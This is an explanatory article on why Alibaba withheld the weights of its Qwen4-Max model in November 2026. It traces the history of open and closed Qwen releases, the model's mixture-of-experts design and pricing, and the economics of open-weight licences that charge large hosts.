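# Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max closed

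## What Alibaba released in November 2026 and what it withheld

Qwen4-Max is the flagship of the Qwen family of large language models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba launched it on 16 November 2026. Customers can use it through Alibaba's servers and apps, but they cannot download it and run it on their own machines, because Alibaba did not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Most Qwen models can be downloaded, and in August Alibaba had released the weights of even the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max.

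Keeping the weights closed has little effect on people who only want answers from the model, since any paying customer can send it requests. It matters more to people who run Qwen models on their own hardware and to companies that host other developers' models and sell access to them. It also excludes researchers who need to examine a model's internals or retrain it.

### Weights and access

During training, a program shows a model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. When training ends, the weights hold everything the model has learned. The software that runs them, called an inference engine, is comparatively simple and often free, so someone who has the weights effectively has the model.

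An API-only model stays on servers that the developer runs or authorises. The customer's software sends it text and gets text back through an application programming interface (API). The developer sets the price, decides who may use the model and what it will refuse, and can change or retire it at any time.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, though the licence may set conditions. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes open-weight models as ones that users can download and customise. Users can also run them offline, keep confidential data on site and go on using the same version for years. A company can shut down an API overnight, but publishing weights is close to irreversible because the company cannot recall the files from other people's disks.

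A fully open-source release includes the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a description of it good enough for others to build something equivalent, all under a licence that lets people use and change the model freely. Open-weight models seldom meet that standard, but companies and journalists call them open source anyway. Alibaba's promise about the smaller Qwen4 models uses the term in this looser sense.

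### The model

Qwen4-Max accepts text, images and video. It processes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and Alibaba bills by the token. Its context window, the largest amount of text it can take into account at once, is one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. The instructions, any attached documents and the conversation so far must all fit within it.

Alibaba says Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, or weights. Only 71 billion of them, about 3%, are active, meaning that they take part in the computation for any one token. Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) gives the 71 billion figure, as does 박 (2026) in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a detailed Korean summary of the launch post.

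Only 3% of Qwen4-Max runs for each token because the model is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, correctly says that only part of the model runs for each request. But the router chooses again at every token, so a long request can use far more than 3% of the model in total.

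Computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, while memory depends on all of them, because the router may select any expert next. Qwen3.8-Max had the same 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active. eWeek's *Alibaba Launches 2.4 Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8-Max for Autonomous AI Tasks* reports Alibaba's claim that this design made the model cheaper and faster to run than a dense model of similar size, in which every parameter works on every token. Qwen4-Max has a quarter fewer active parameters, so it needs little computation for its size, but all 2.4 trillion parameters must still be held in memory.

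The 2.4 trillion parameters are only what Alibaba calls the backbone. 박 lists a further 328 billion for a component named N-gram embedding, which looks up short runs of tokens in a large table. The table adds capacity with almost no extra computation and brings the total to about 2.7 trillion parameters, though news reports generally give 2.4 trillion.

The long context window called for a different way to save computation. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with the ones before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. According to 박, the Qwen team's design repeats a block of four layers. Three compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size. The other uses a lightweight index to find the relevant stretches of earlier text and attends only to those.

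박 points out that the Qwen team published no detailed equations for the new components, and that its chart of the training run marks progress in per cent, so outsiders cannot tell how much text went into the model. Releasing the weights would have revealed some of this, because running a model requires code that specifies its structure. The amount of training text would have stayed secret unless Alibaba chose to state it.

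### Dates, products and price

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on Wednesday 11 November. Developers could use the model through Token Plan, an Alibaba subscription, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026), and it was also available for early use in Alibaba's Qwen app, QwenStudio, workplace agent QwenWork and coding tool Qoder. General release followed on Monday 16 November. From that day, developers could also call the model through QwenCloud, Alibaba's platform for selling access to its models, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

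The list price on QwenCloud is $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, Stan reported. At those prices, summarizing a 100,000-token report in 5,000 tokens would cost about 17 cents. Text that the servers have recently processed and still hold in a cache is much cheaper. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese launch notice, gives a price in China of 0.5 yuan (about seven US cents) per million cached tokens. The discount matters most for agents, programs in which the model works through a task over many steps and typically receives the whole history again at each one.

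Alibaba emphasized the saving over Qwen3.8-Max. On Work360, its internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62%. In yuan, it fell from 26.58 to 11.16, or 58%. Some of the saving came from the model using between 24% and 35% fewer tokens per task. The rest came from price cuts of 25% on input and 70% on cached input, as 박 sets out. Alibaba made these measurements itself, and they cover what a customer pays for its service. They give little indication of what it would cost someone else to run the model.

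### What Alibaba promised

The launch post discusses openness only in its closing paragraph. In 박's rendering, the Qwen team described Max as just the first appearance of Qwen4 and wrote that smaller models, sharing Max's lineage and the same generation of training techniques, were due for release as open source. The team gave no sizes or dates for these models and wrote nothing about Max's own weights. On 17 November, the Qwen account on Hugging Face, where Alibaba publishes its downloadable models, held no Qwen4 weights.

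News reports worded the promise slightly differently. 钛媒体 wrote that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would come out one after another. Bloomberg reported that they would be available "soon", which is firmer than anything in 박's rendering of the post. These wordings are vague about size. A 400-billion-parameter model or one that fits on a phone would keep the promise, since both are smaller than a model of 2.4 trillion parameters. The first open Qwen4 release came on 4 December, the date of *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) on Hugging Face's blog.

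When Alibaba launched its two previous flagships, it said whether their weights would be open. In May, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the launch post for Qwen3.7-Max, opened by calling the model "our latest proprietary model". On 3 August, Alibaba (2026) announced the Qwen3.8-Max API and said in the same announcement that the weights were "scheduled for release next week". In November, the company did not say whether Qwen4-Max would be open or closed.

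Such an omission is weak evidence of a permanent policy. Stan wrote that Alibaba "is keeping its weights closed", which fairly describes the launch, but Alibaba has neither ruled out publishing them later nor committed to it. Publishing them would not contradict anything in the launch post. Customers can plan only on having access through the API.

### The search for a stated reason

Alibaba has given no known reason for withholding the weights. Its launch post does not mention them, and the quarterly results that followed on 19 November did not explain the decision either. *阿里2027财年第二季度财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of those results, gives the model's size and Alibaba's claim that it performs at a leading international level, but does not mention how the company distributes it.

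On the earnings call that evening, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), discussed Qwen4-Max in his prepared remarks. According to the Chinese transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), Wu gave the size of the backbone and ranked the model among the world's best at coding and agent tasks, then moved on to partners and apps. He did not mention the weights in the prepared remarks. Much of the prepared text concerns the growth of the cloud business and Alibaba's own AI chips, which are also the main subjects of Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026).

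Another remark from the call comes closer. 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*, a short item in the Chinese business paper National Business Daily, reported Wu's view on whether models or applications will matter more. Wu said the two would grow together. He said an app without a distinctive and stronger model of its own would struggle to keep users over the long term, and that if many apps ran on the same model, users could easily swap one for another. The passage is not in the prepared remarks, so it presumably came in answer to a question.

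Wu's argument that a shared model makes apps interchangeable fits Alibaba's decision only in part. If the argument is right, a company with apps to promote has a motive to keep its best model to itself. But Wu was talking about apps and models in general, and Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max to outside developers through QwenCloud, where they can build competing apps on it without the weights. To make the model set its own apps apart, Alibaba would have had to close the API too. The remark shows that Wu sees commercial value in a distinctive model, but not why Alibaba withheld this one.

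Alibaba has not explained the decision, so any account of its motive is an inference. There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that Alibaba returned to its usual practice. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted in August that Qwen3.8-Max was the first of Alibaba's top-tier Max models with downloadable weights, so that release may be the one that needs explaining. The second explanation is commercial. Alibaba's cloud business earns money when customers use the model on its servers, and it could lose some of that money to other hosts if the weights were public. The third is safety. The Qwen team wrote in the launch post about removing training data that would help attackers and about reducing the risk of help with weapons, and a developer worried about misuse has more control over a model that stays on its own servers.

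## Whether closing the flagship broke with Qwen's past practice

Closing Qwen4-Max broke with one precedent, set three months earlier in August 2026, when Alibaba first published the weights of a Max model. Before then, it had published the weights of many other Qwen models, including some very large ones that journalists also called flagships. Much of the disagreement over whether Alibaba abandoned a tradition comes from the word "flagship", which can mean either Alibaba's best model or the largest one that people can download. For much of Qwen's history, these were different models.

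### The two views

The summary of Stan's launch report presents the closure as a break with past practice: "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed." There is a good case for this view. Alibaba began publishing Qwen models in August 2023, and over the next two and a half years the largest downloadable one grew from 7 billion to 397 billion parameters. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, an article on the September 2025 releases by the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised Alibaba as a developer that "has put open releases first". By November 2026 Qwen had more downloads than any other open-weight family, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). Alibaba had even opened the weights of its Max model in August. Developers who had built on Qwen from the start had good reason to expect that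 they could download the next big model too.

On the other view, Alibaba has long kept its best model closed, and opening one in August was the departure. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the practice to the release of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and describes the August opening as a strategic shift. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article from 腾讯科技, the technology news service of Alibaba's rival Tencent, goes back further. It traces two separate lines of Qwen models to the early releases, one open-weight and the other made up of larger, closed Max models.

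Alibaba came close to stating this as a policy. Alibaba Cloud's product documentation, *Qwen LLMs* (October 2025), described Qwen-Max as the best-performing model in the series and told customers that, compared with the open versions, "the commercial models offer the latest capabilities and improvements". This implies that the free models will usually be slightly behind the commercial ones.

### The releases since 2023

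The table lists the main releases. "Custom" means a licence that Alibaba wrote, with conditions on some commercial uses. Closed models have no entry under licence because Alibaba did not release their weights.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Open | Custom |
| September 2023 | Qwen-14B | 14 billion | Open | Custom |
| November 2023 | Qwen-72B | 72 billion | Open | Custom |
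| By April 2024 | Qwen1.5-110B | 110 billion | Open | Custom |
| April 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428 | Undisclosed, above 110 billion | Closed | – |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | 72 billion | Open | Custom |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | Open | Custom |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | "Hundred-billion" scale | Closed | – |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | Closed | – |
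| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Undisclosed | Closed | – |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Undisclosed | Closed | – |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Open, in a reduced version | Custom |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 2.4 trillion | No known release | – |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Closed | – |

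Alibaba was already keeping a model closed in Qwen's first year. In an overview from late 2023, the Qwen team wrote that it had developed models of five sizes and opened four of them. It did not give the fifth model's name or size, calling it only its "largest proprietary" model. Alibaba presented even the open models of that period as versions of a product it kept closed. Salmon (2023), in *Alibaba Cloud open-sources two large language models for AI community*, described Qwen-72B as a version of Tongyi Qianwen, Alibaba's proprietary foundation model.

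The Max name is also older than January 2025. Alibaba Cloud's documentation lists dated versions of Qwen-Max from 3 April 2024 onwards, and Qwen2.5-Max is the first listed with a generation number as well as a date. When the Qwen team announced the version of 28 April 2024, it contrasted the new model with the Qwen1.5 series, for which it had released the weights of models with up to 110 billion parameters. The new model was larger, and the team offered it through a demo, an API and an app.

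Alibaba treated the next Max models the same way. *Alibaba Qwen 2.5*, a technical primer, describes Qwen2.5-Max as free to use in Alibaba's chat service but not available to download. Alibaba Cloud's product page, *qwen-max*, gives its size only as "the hundred-billion parameter scale". In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, from September 2025, the Qwen team called that model its largest and most capable to date and invited readers to try it by API or chat. The following April, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* was more explicit, introducing the model as a "hosted proprietary model". Of the eight Max releases in the table, Alibaba is known to have published weights for one.

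Some of Qwen's open models were freer to use than others. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *62 posts tagged “qwen”* that with Qwen2, in June 2024, Alibaba switched from its custom Tongyi Qianwen licence to Apache 2.0, which permits free commercial use and modification. The switch covered every Qwen2 model except the largest, Qwen2-72B. According to *More, Better Open Source Options*, the next generation's 72-billion-parameter model also required special arrangements for commercial use.

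Alibaba did not put its largest open model under Apache 2.0 until Qwen3, which the *Qwen3 model card* dates to 29 April 2025. It did the same with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, whose licence appears in NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-NVFP4* (2026), the documentation for a compressed copy. The practice of releasing the largest open model under a permissive licence therefore covers about a year, from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5.

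### The largest open model and the best model

If "flagship" means the largest open model, Qwen did have a tradition of releasing its flagships. Its largest open model grew tenfold in the first four months and passed 100 billion parameters within nine. It then shrank for two generations before growing again to 235 billion and 397 billion. Even 腾讯科技, which stresses the closed line, notes that Qwen had opened "flagship" models several times before August 2026. Stan's plural "flagships" is defensible in that sense.

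By this measure, though, Alibaba began moving away from open weights in the spring of 2026, well before Qwen4-Max. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the May launch, reported that Alibaba had closed Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. The open models it names from that generation, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each have less than a tenth as many parameters as the open model released in February. Alibaba had also begun charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. The article describes these changes as a shift from open to closed models and suggests that Alibaba wanted revenue from its top models more than reach.

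The same article says the changes followed turnover in the Qwen team's leadership. It gives no evidence beyond the timing that the turnover caused them, and new leaders cannot explain a practice that Alibaba had followed with Max models since 2024.

The history looks different if we track Alibaba's best model instead of its largest, although the best is harder to identify. The first closed Max models were barely ahead of the open ones. The Qwen team reported ratings of 1186 for Qwen-Max-0428 and 1172 for the open Qwen1.5-110B on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On the usual Elo scale, a 14-point gap means the stronger model should win about 52% of comparisons.

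In September 2025, Alibaba's best model on at least one outside measure was one that anyone could download. The closed Qwen3-Max had more than four times as many parameters as the open Qwen3-235B-A22B. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that Qwen3-Max nevertheless scored just behind the open model on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. One likely reason is that Qwen3-Max launched without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

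This is the strongest evidence that Alibaba did not always keep its best model for itself, but it does little to show that Alibaba meant to give its best model away. The company was promoting Qwen3-Max as its most capable model while keeping the weights closed, and it was already training a reasoning version. February 2026 is harder to judge because Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was less than half the size of Qwen3-Max but a generation newer, so size alone does not show which was better.

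By May, Alibaba's closed flagship was again clearly ahead of its open models. DeepLearning.AI ranked the closed Qwen3.7-Max as the strongest Chinese model on the Intelligence Index and described the open Qwen3.6 models as less capable. Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max only as a service, but three months later it released the weights of its best model.

### The August 2026 exception

Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen3.8-Max in mid-July at a tenth of the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max*. The Qwen team gave the number of parameters and ranked the model just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but published no test results at that stage.

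*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the full launch to 2 August, while Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, dates it to Monday 3 August. The difference is probably due to time zones. Alibaba published the promised weights on 13 August, according to 腾讯科技. That was ten days after the 3 August date and within the week that Alibaba had named, although the DeepLearning.AI article gives the timing as "within a week".

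The files carry the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, after the model's total and active parameters. On the accompanying model card, the Qwen team wrote that the release brought a Max-class model to the public "for the first time". The same card sets out how the download differs from the product on Alibaba's servers:

- The download handles only text. The API version also accepts images and video.
- It reasons at length before every answer, and users cannot switch this off. API customers can, which saves tokens on easy questions.
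- Its native context window is 262,144 tokens, about a quarter of the million that API customers get by default.
- Alibaba's built-in tools come only with the API version.

DeepLearning.AI wrote that the weights did not include the million-token context window, but according to the model card, users can extend the window to 1,010,000 tokens. The missing image and video input is a bigger limitation, because Alibaba had trained Qwen3.8-Max to check its own work by looking at the rendered result, such as a web page it had just built, and a text-only model cannot do that.

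Even in August, Alibaba kept part of its flagship closed and attached a custom licence with conditions for large businesses to the weights it released. By contrast, it released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B with all its capabilities under Apache 2.0. 腾讯科技 says developers commonly offer a plain download and an enhanced cloud version, since this lets them publish weights and still have something to sell. The Shanghai company MiniMax did much the same with its video model H3, offering some of the components that improve picture quality only in the cloud.

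Alibaba offered little explanation for opening Qwen3.8. On the model card, the Qwen team introduced it as following "widespread community adoption" of the two previous open series, which hardly explains the decision. Zhang reported that the aim was to cut costs and remove barriers for developers. The report also quoted the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who argued that publishing weights creates an ecosystem of developers who build on a company's technology, and that this is worth more in the long run than selling API access. Even if Ma is right, the argument applied equally to Qwen3.7-Max in May and Qwen4-Max in November, which Alibaba kept closed.

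Competition fits the dates better. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days later. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, The Decoder reported, a week before Alibaba announced that it would publish Qwen3.8-Max's. While Alibaba's best models were closed, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had been trading the lead among open-weight models. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, the day after Alibaba published its weights, so that model was part of the same competition but is unlikely to have prompted Alibaba's decision.

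Pressure from an open rival had not always led Alibaba to release its weights. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the industry with its open-weight V3 and R1 models, Alibaba responded with Qwen2.5-Max and kept it closed. If Kimi K3 prompted the August opening, something else must have changed since then, perhaps how far Alibaba had fallen behind in open models.

Willison called the August release a reversal of the decision on Qwen3.7-Max. He also passed on another writer's suggestion that a recent speech by Xi Jinping had influenced the release. In the speech, Xi urged China to encourage open source and sharing. The only evidence for the link is that the speech came shortly before the release. If the speech did influence it, that influence was not enough to keep the next flagship open.

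### The September update

Alibaba's best model was probably downloadable, even in reduced form, for less than three weeks. On 2 September the company released Qwen3.8-Max-0902, a version of the same model trained further for coding and office work, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). The extra training raised its web development rating on Code Arena, where people vote on competing models' work, by 22 points to 1691. That put it first, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, according to 钛媒体's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max*.

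Further training changes a model's weights, so people who had downloaded the August files did not get the improvement. 钛媒体 lists the API and Alibaba's own apps as the ways to use the new version and does not mention a download. No later release of its weights is known. Alibaba was still publishing some other models. A week earlier it had opened Qwen3.8-Flash, with 125 billion parameters, according to DoNews' *Qwen3.8-Max*, a Chinese news index. But it had apparently stopped publishing its top model nearly eleven weeks before it launched Qwen4-Max.

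An unpublished update is weaker evidence of policy than an unpublished flagship, because a developer may not think every revision is worth a separate release. Still, it makes the August release look more like a one-off than the start of a routine. Alibaba had not promised to open later Max models, though the model card's phrase "for the first time" may have led people to expect it.

Alibaba had no long practice of opening its top model, so closing Qwen4-Max in November broke only with the opening of Qwen3.8-Max and the hopes it had raised. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* contrasts Qwen4-Max only with its immediate predecessor, which is more accurate than most launch coverage. Alibaba's silence about the weights also had a precedent. Its September 2025 launch post for Qwen3-Max explained how to get an API key but did not mention that the model was closed.

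## The commercial explanation: selling access through Alibaba's cloud

Training a large model is mostly a fixed cost. The developer pays for chips, electricity, data and researchers before release, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Running the model is a variable cost, because every request uses chip time. To recover the cost of training from API sales, the developer has to charge more per token than it spends on running the model.

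Publishing the weights lets other companies sell the same model. A third-party host pays for chips but not for training, so it can make a profit at a lower price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running a model costs $1 per million tokens and the developer needs another $1 to recover its training costs. The developer has to charge $2, while a host with the same running costs can charge $1.30 and still make 30 cents. The developer must either cut its price and write off part of its training costs, or keep its price and lose customers.

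Closing the weights prevents other companies from selling access to Qwen4-Max, though Alibaba would still face competition from other models. Every paying user of Qwen4-Max has to go through Alibaba, and customers who come for the model may also buy storage and other cloud services.

It is less clear how much hosts undercut developers on price. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted in August that the main benefit of the open weights would be lower prices, as hosts competed to serve a model too big for most teams to run themselves. The best evidence comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is even larger. According to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, at least ten companies were selling access to K3 by late August, many of them running it on their own chips. Moonshot charged about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Two American hosts, Together AI and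 Modal, charged about the same, and DigitalOcean charged slightly less.

This competition is much milder than the simple argument implies. The article calls the similar prices surprising, since hosts have different costs and could set their own prices, but it reports no evidence that Moonshot fixed the prices. They may be similar partly because some hosts owe Moonshot a share of their revenue, which leaves them less room for discounts.

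### Alibaba's results for the September quarter

On 19 November, three days after launching Qwen4-Max, Alibaba published its results for July to September. The table shows the figures relevant to its AI business, as reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Adjusted profit here means adjusted EBITA, which excludes interest, tax, amortisation and some one-off items.

| Measure | Billion yuan | Change from a year earlier |
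|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 60.97 | Up 53% |
| Revenue from AI-related products, within cloud | 17.92 | At least doubled |
| Cloud adjusted profit | 8.84 | Up 121% |
| Revenue of the AI lab and apps unit | 4.44 | Up 51% |
| Adjusted result of the AI lab and apps unit | −10.50 | Loss was 3.44 |
| Capital spending | 50.48 | Up 60% |
| Free cash flow | −34.47 | Larger outflow |

The unit that develops Qwen and runs the consumer and office apps lost more than the whole cloud business earned. Alibaba blamed the wider loss on investment in AI and the cost of running the Qwen app. The loss was still smaller than the previous quarter's 13.9 billion yuan. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was negative, and Eddie Wu did not expect it to turn positive again until the second half of 2028.

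Cloud is the part of Alibaba's AI business that already earns money. Cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64%, up from 45% in the June quarter, a rate that Alibaba Group (2026) had already presented as an acceleration. AI-related products brought in about $2.67 billion, by Global Times' conversion. They made up 49% of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers, according to the transcript of Wu's remarks in 中财网.

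Wu also repeated a target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue in 2030, with a profit margin above 20%. The 49% figure implies that recurring external revenue was running at about $22 billion a year, excluding sales of computing equipment. To hit the target, Alibaba would have to roughly quadruple external revenue in four years, or increase it by about 40% a year.

That had just become harder. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) reports that Wu, citing new US export rules and uncertain chip supplies, cut the forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. The article also describes how Alibaba had reorganised around what it calls the token business, which sells model use by the token. Alibaba set up a new business group for this near the end of the first quarter of 2026, shortly before it began closing more of its models.

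Alibaba has good reason to want every paying user of its best model on its own cloud, but the results are weak evidence that this is why it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed.

For one thing, they do not show how much Alibaba earns from selling access to Qwen. AI-related product revenue also includes computing power that other AI labs rent to train and run their own models, and Alibaba would earn that money whether or not Qwen4-Max was open. Wu expected, in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip, Flagship Model and Rebuilt Cloud Stack*, that model and application services would reach 10 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue in the June quarter, about a seventh of the yearly rate for all AI-related products a quarter later. The two categories may not match exactly, and model sales have probably grown since, but selling access to models seems to have been a minor part of the AI cloud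 business.

The timing also gives the commercial explanation little support. 饶 lists Qwen4-Max among the September launches, but the model came out in November, so the results include no revenue from it. They do cover about seven weeks when anyone could download the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and cloud growth sped up that quarter. Open weights therefore did no visible harm to the cloud business, although growth might have been faster without them, and demand from AI labs could have hidden a loss of model customers.

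Alibaba was also under pressure to make money in August, when it published the weights of its best model. It was already spending heavily, the lab and apps unit was losing even more, and the token business was several months old. A commercial explanation has to account for that release too. Most likely, Alibaba thought it could charge for an open model.

### Licences that charge large users

A developer can publish a model's weights and still stop hosts from using them for nothing. The licence can let most people use the weights freely but make large companies pay, as Alibaba's did for Qwen3.8-Max.

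*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes that licence as similar to the MIT licence, which is short and permissive, but with two added conditions. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. A company that sells the model as a service, or a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence from Alibaba once revenue passes $50 million a year.

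eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) adds some detail. It describes the second group of products as "AI work assistants", and says that the $50 million applies to a business's aggregate revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt, as are some single-purpose tools. The two accounts differ on whose revenue counts. On eWeek's reading it is the revenue of the whole business, while the DeepLearning.AI article can be read as counting only the revenue of the product built on Qwen.

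凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026) relays in Chinese a Reuters report, published before the weights came out, that Alibaba intended to take a share of revenue from major users of Qwen3.8-Max but had not yet settled the percentage. Until then, developers had paid Alibaba when they ran its open models on Alibaba Cloud but had mostly paid it nothing when they ran them in their own data centres. The licence extended charges to models run in those data centres, at least for large businesses.

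Moonshot had introduced similar terms weeks earlier. According to the same report, any company that sold Kimi K3 as a service and had more than $20 million in yearly sales needed a commercial agreement with Moonshot, which could ask for up to 30% of the revenue.

The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* is broader than that summary. It applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which it defines as giving outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million from any source over any 12 consecutive months, the company must reach an agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose. A large cloud company would therefore need an agreement before selling any K3 tokens. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because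 almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

The 30% figure is what Moonshot has asked for, according to Reuters' sources. The licence does not mention any percentage. A host whose revenue passes $20 million must negotiate a price with Moonshot.

Alibaba's threshold is higher than Moonshot's, but its licence covers more kinds of product. Moonshot's definition leaves out finished products in which the model only powers particular features, which probably excludes most coding assistants. Alibaba's licence specifically includes them. Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork compete with such products, so the clause protects its apps as well as its API. This fits Wu's remark that apps built on the same model are easy to swap.

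Alibaba had other ways to steer people towards its cloud without closing the weights. It left image and video input out of the Qwen3.8-Max download, and on the model card Qwen recommended using the model through an API and named Alibaba's own service first. eWeek sees the free Qwen3.8-27B as part of the same plan. The plan depends on developers starting with the small model and outgrowing it, at which point they have to pay for the large one through the API or a licence.

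### What a host would pay

Much depends on the terms. Suppose two hosting companies each earn $12 million a year from serving the same large model, but one has $30 million in total yearly revenue and the other has $200 million. At Qwen4-Max's list prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, $12 million would pay for five trillion input tokens and one trillion output tokens.

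| Terms | Host with $30 million in revenue | Host with $200 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max licence | Pays nothing | Needs an agreement, on eWeek's reading; Alibaba's share is not public |
| Kimi K3 licence | Needs an agreement; pays $3.6 million at 30% | Needs an agreement; pays $3.6 million at 30% |
| Closed weights, as with Qwen4-Max | Cannot run the model | Cannot run the model |

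Neither company is big enough for the rules on crediting the model to apply. If only revenue from products built on Qwen counts toward Alibaba's $50 million threshold, the larger host would pay nothing either.

With closed weights, both hosts lose the business. At most, they could resell Alibaba's API, if Alibaba allowed it, by passing on customers' requests and adding a markup. 腾讯科技 points out that reselling differs from hosting because a reseller manages no chips and can't run the model more cheaply than its supplier. If all of a host's customers moved to QwenCloud and paid list price, Alibaba would receive $12 million instead of a share of it.

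But Alibaba would also have to pay to run the model. Under a 30% licence, it would receive $3.6 million and the host would pay the running costs. Even if every customer moved to Alibaba's cloud, closing the weights would earn more only if Alibaba kept over 30% of the $12 million after its own costs. Some customers would surely switch to Kimi K3 or another open model. If Alibaba kept half of each dollar, it would need to win 60% of the host's sales to match the licence.

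Alibaba does not publish its profit margin on model access. Its cloud business had a 14.5% margin in the September quarter, which on $12 million of revenue would be $1.74 million, less than half of the licence income. The margin on additional tokens is probably higher, because the 14.5% is what remains after salaries, sales costs and many other expenses that would hardly rise with a few more customers. Customers who move to Alibaba may also buy other services, and Wu credited part of the cloud unit's growth to such connections between its products. Keeping the weights closed could therefore earn Alibaba more or less than licensing them, depending heavily on whether large hosts would agree to pay 30%.

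Small hosts pay Alibaba nothing under the Qwen3.8-Max licence, so Alibaba gains from any customer who moves from them to QwenCloud, provided that it serves that customer at a profit. Alibaba could also have made small hosts pay by setting a lower threshold in the licence, as Moonshot did.

### Whether such licences have earned money

A licence fee is only worth something if the developer can collect it. Moonshot has signed some agreements, but how much it has earned from them is not public. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters story from 26 August, reported that some smaller cloud platforms had accepted revenue sharing, but Reuters' sources gave no details. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, announced a similar agreement in July without disclosing how the revenue would be split.

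Moonshot was still negotiating larger deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3-related services. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not settled how to divide the money, what data Moonshot would see or how to check the number of tokens sold.

The last of these is a basic weakness of charging by licence. Alibaba's servers count every token sold through its own API, but when another company runs the model, only that company knows how much it has sold. 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) argues that the two sides need an auditing method they both trust, since the amount owed depends on those sales. Alibaba avoids this problem by keeping the weights closed.

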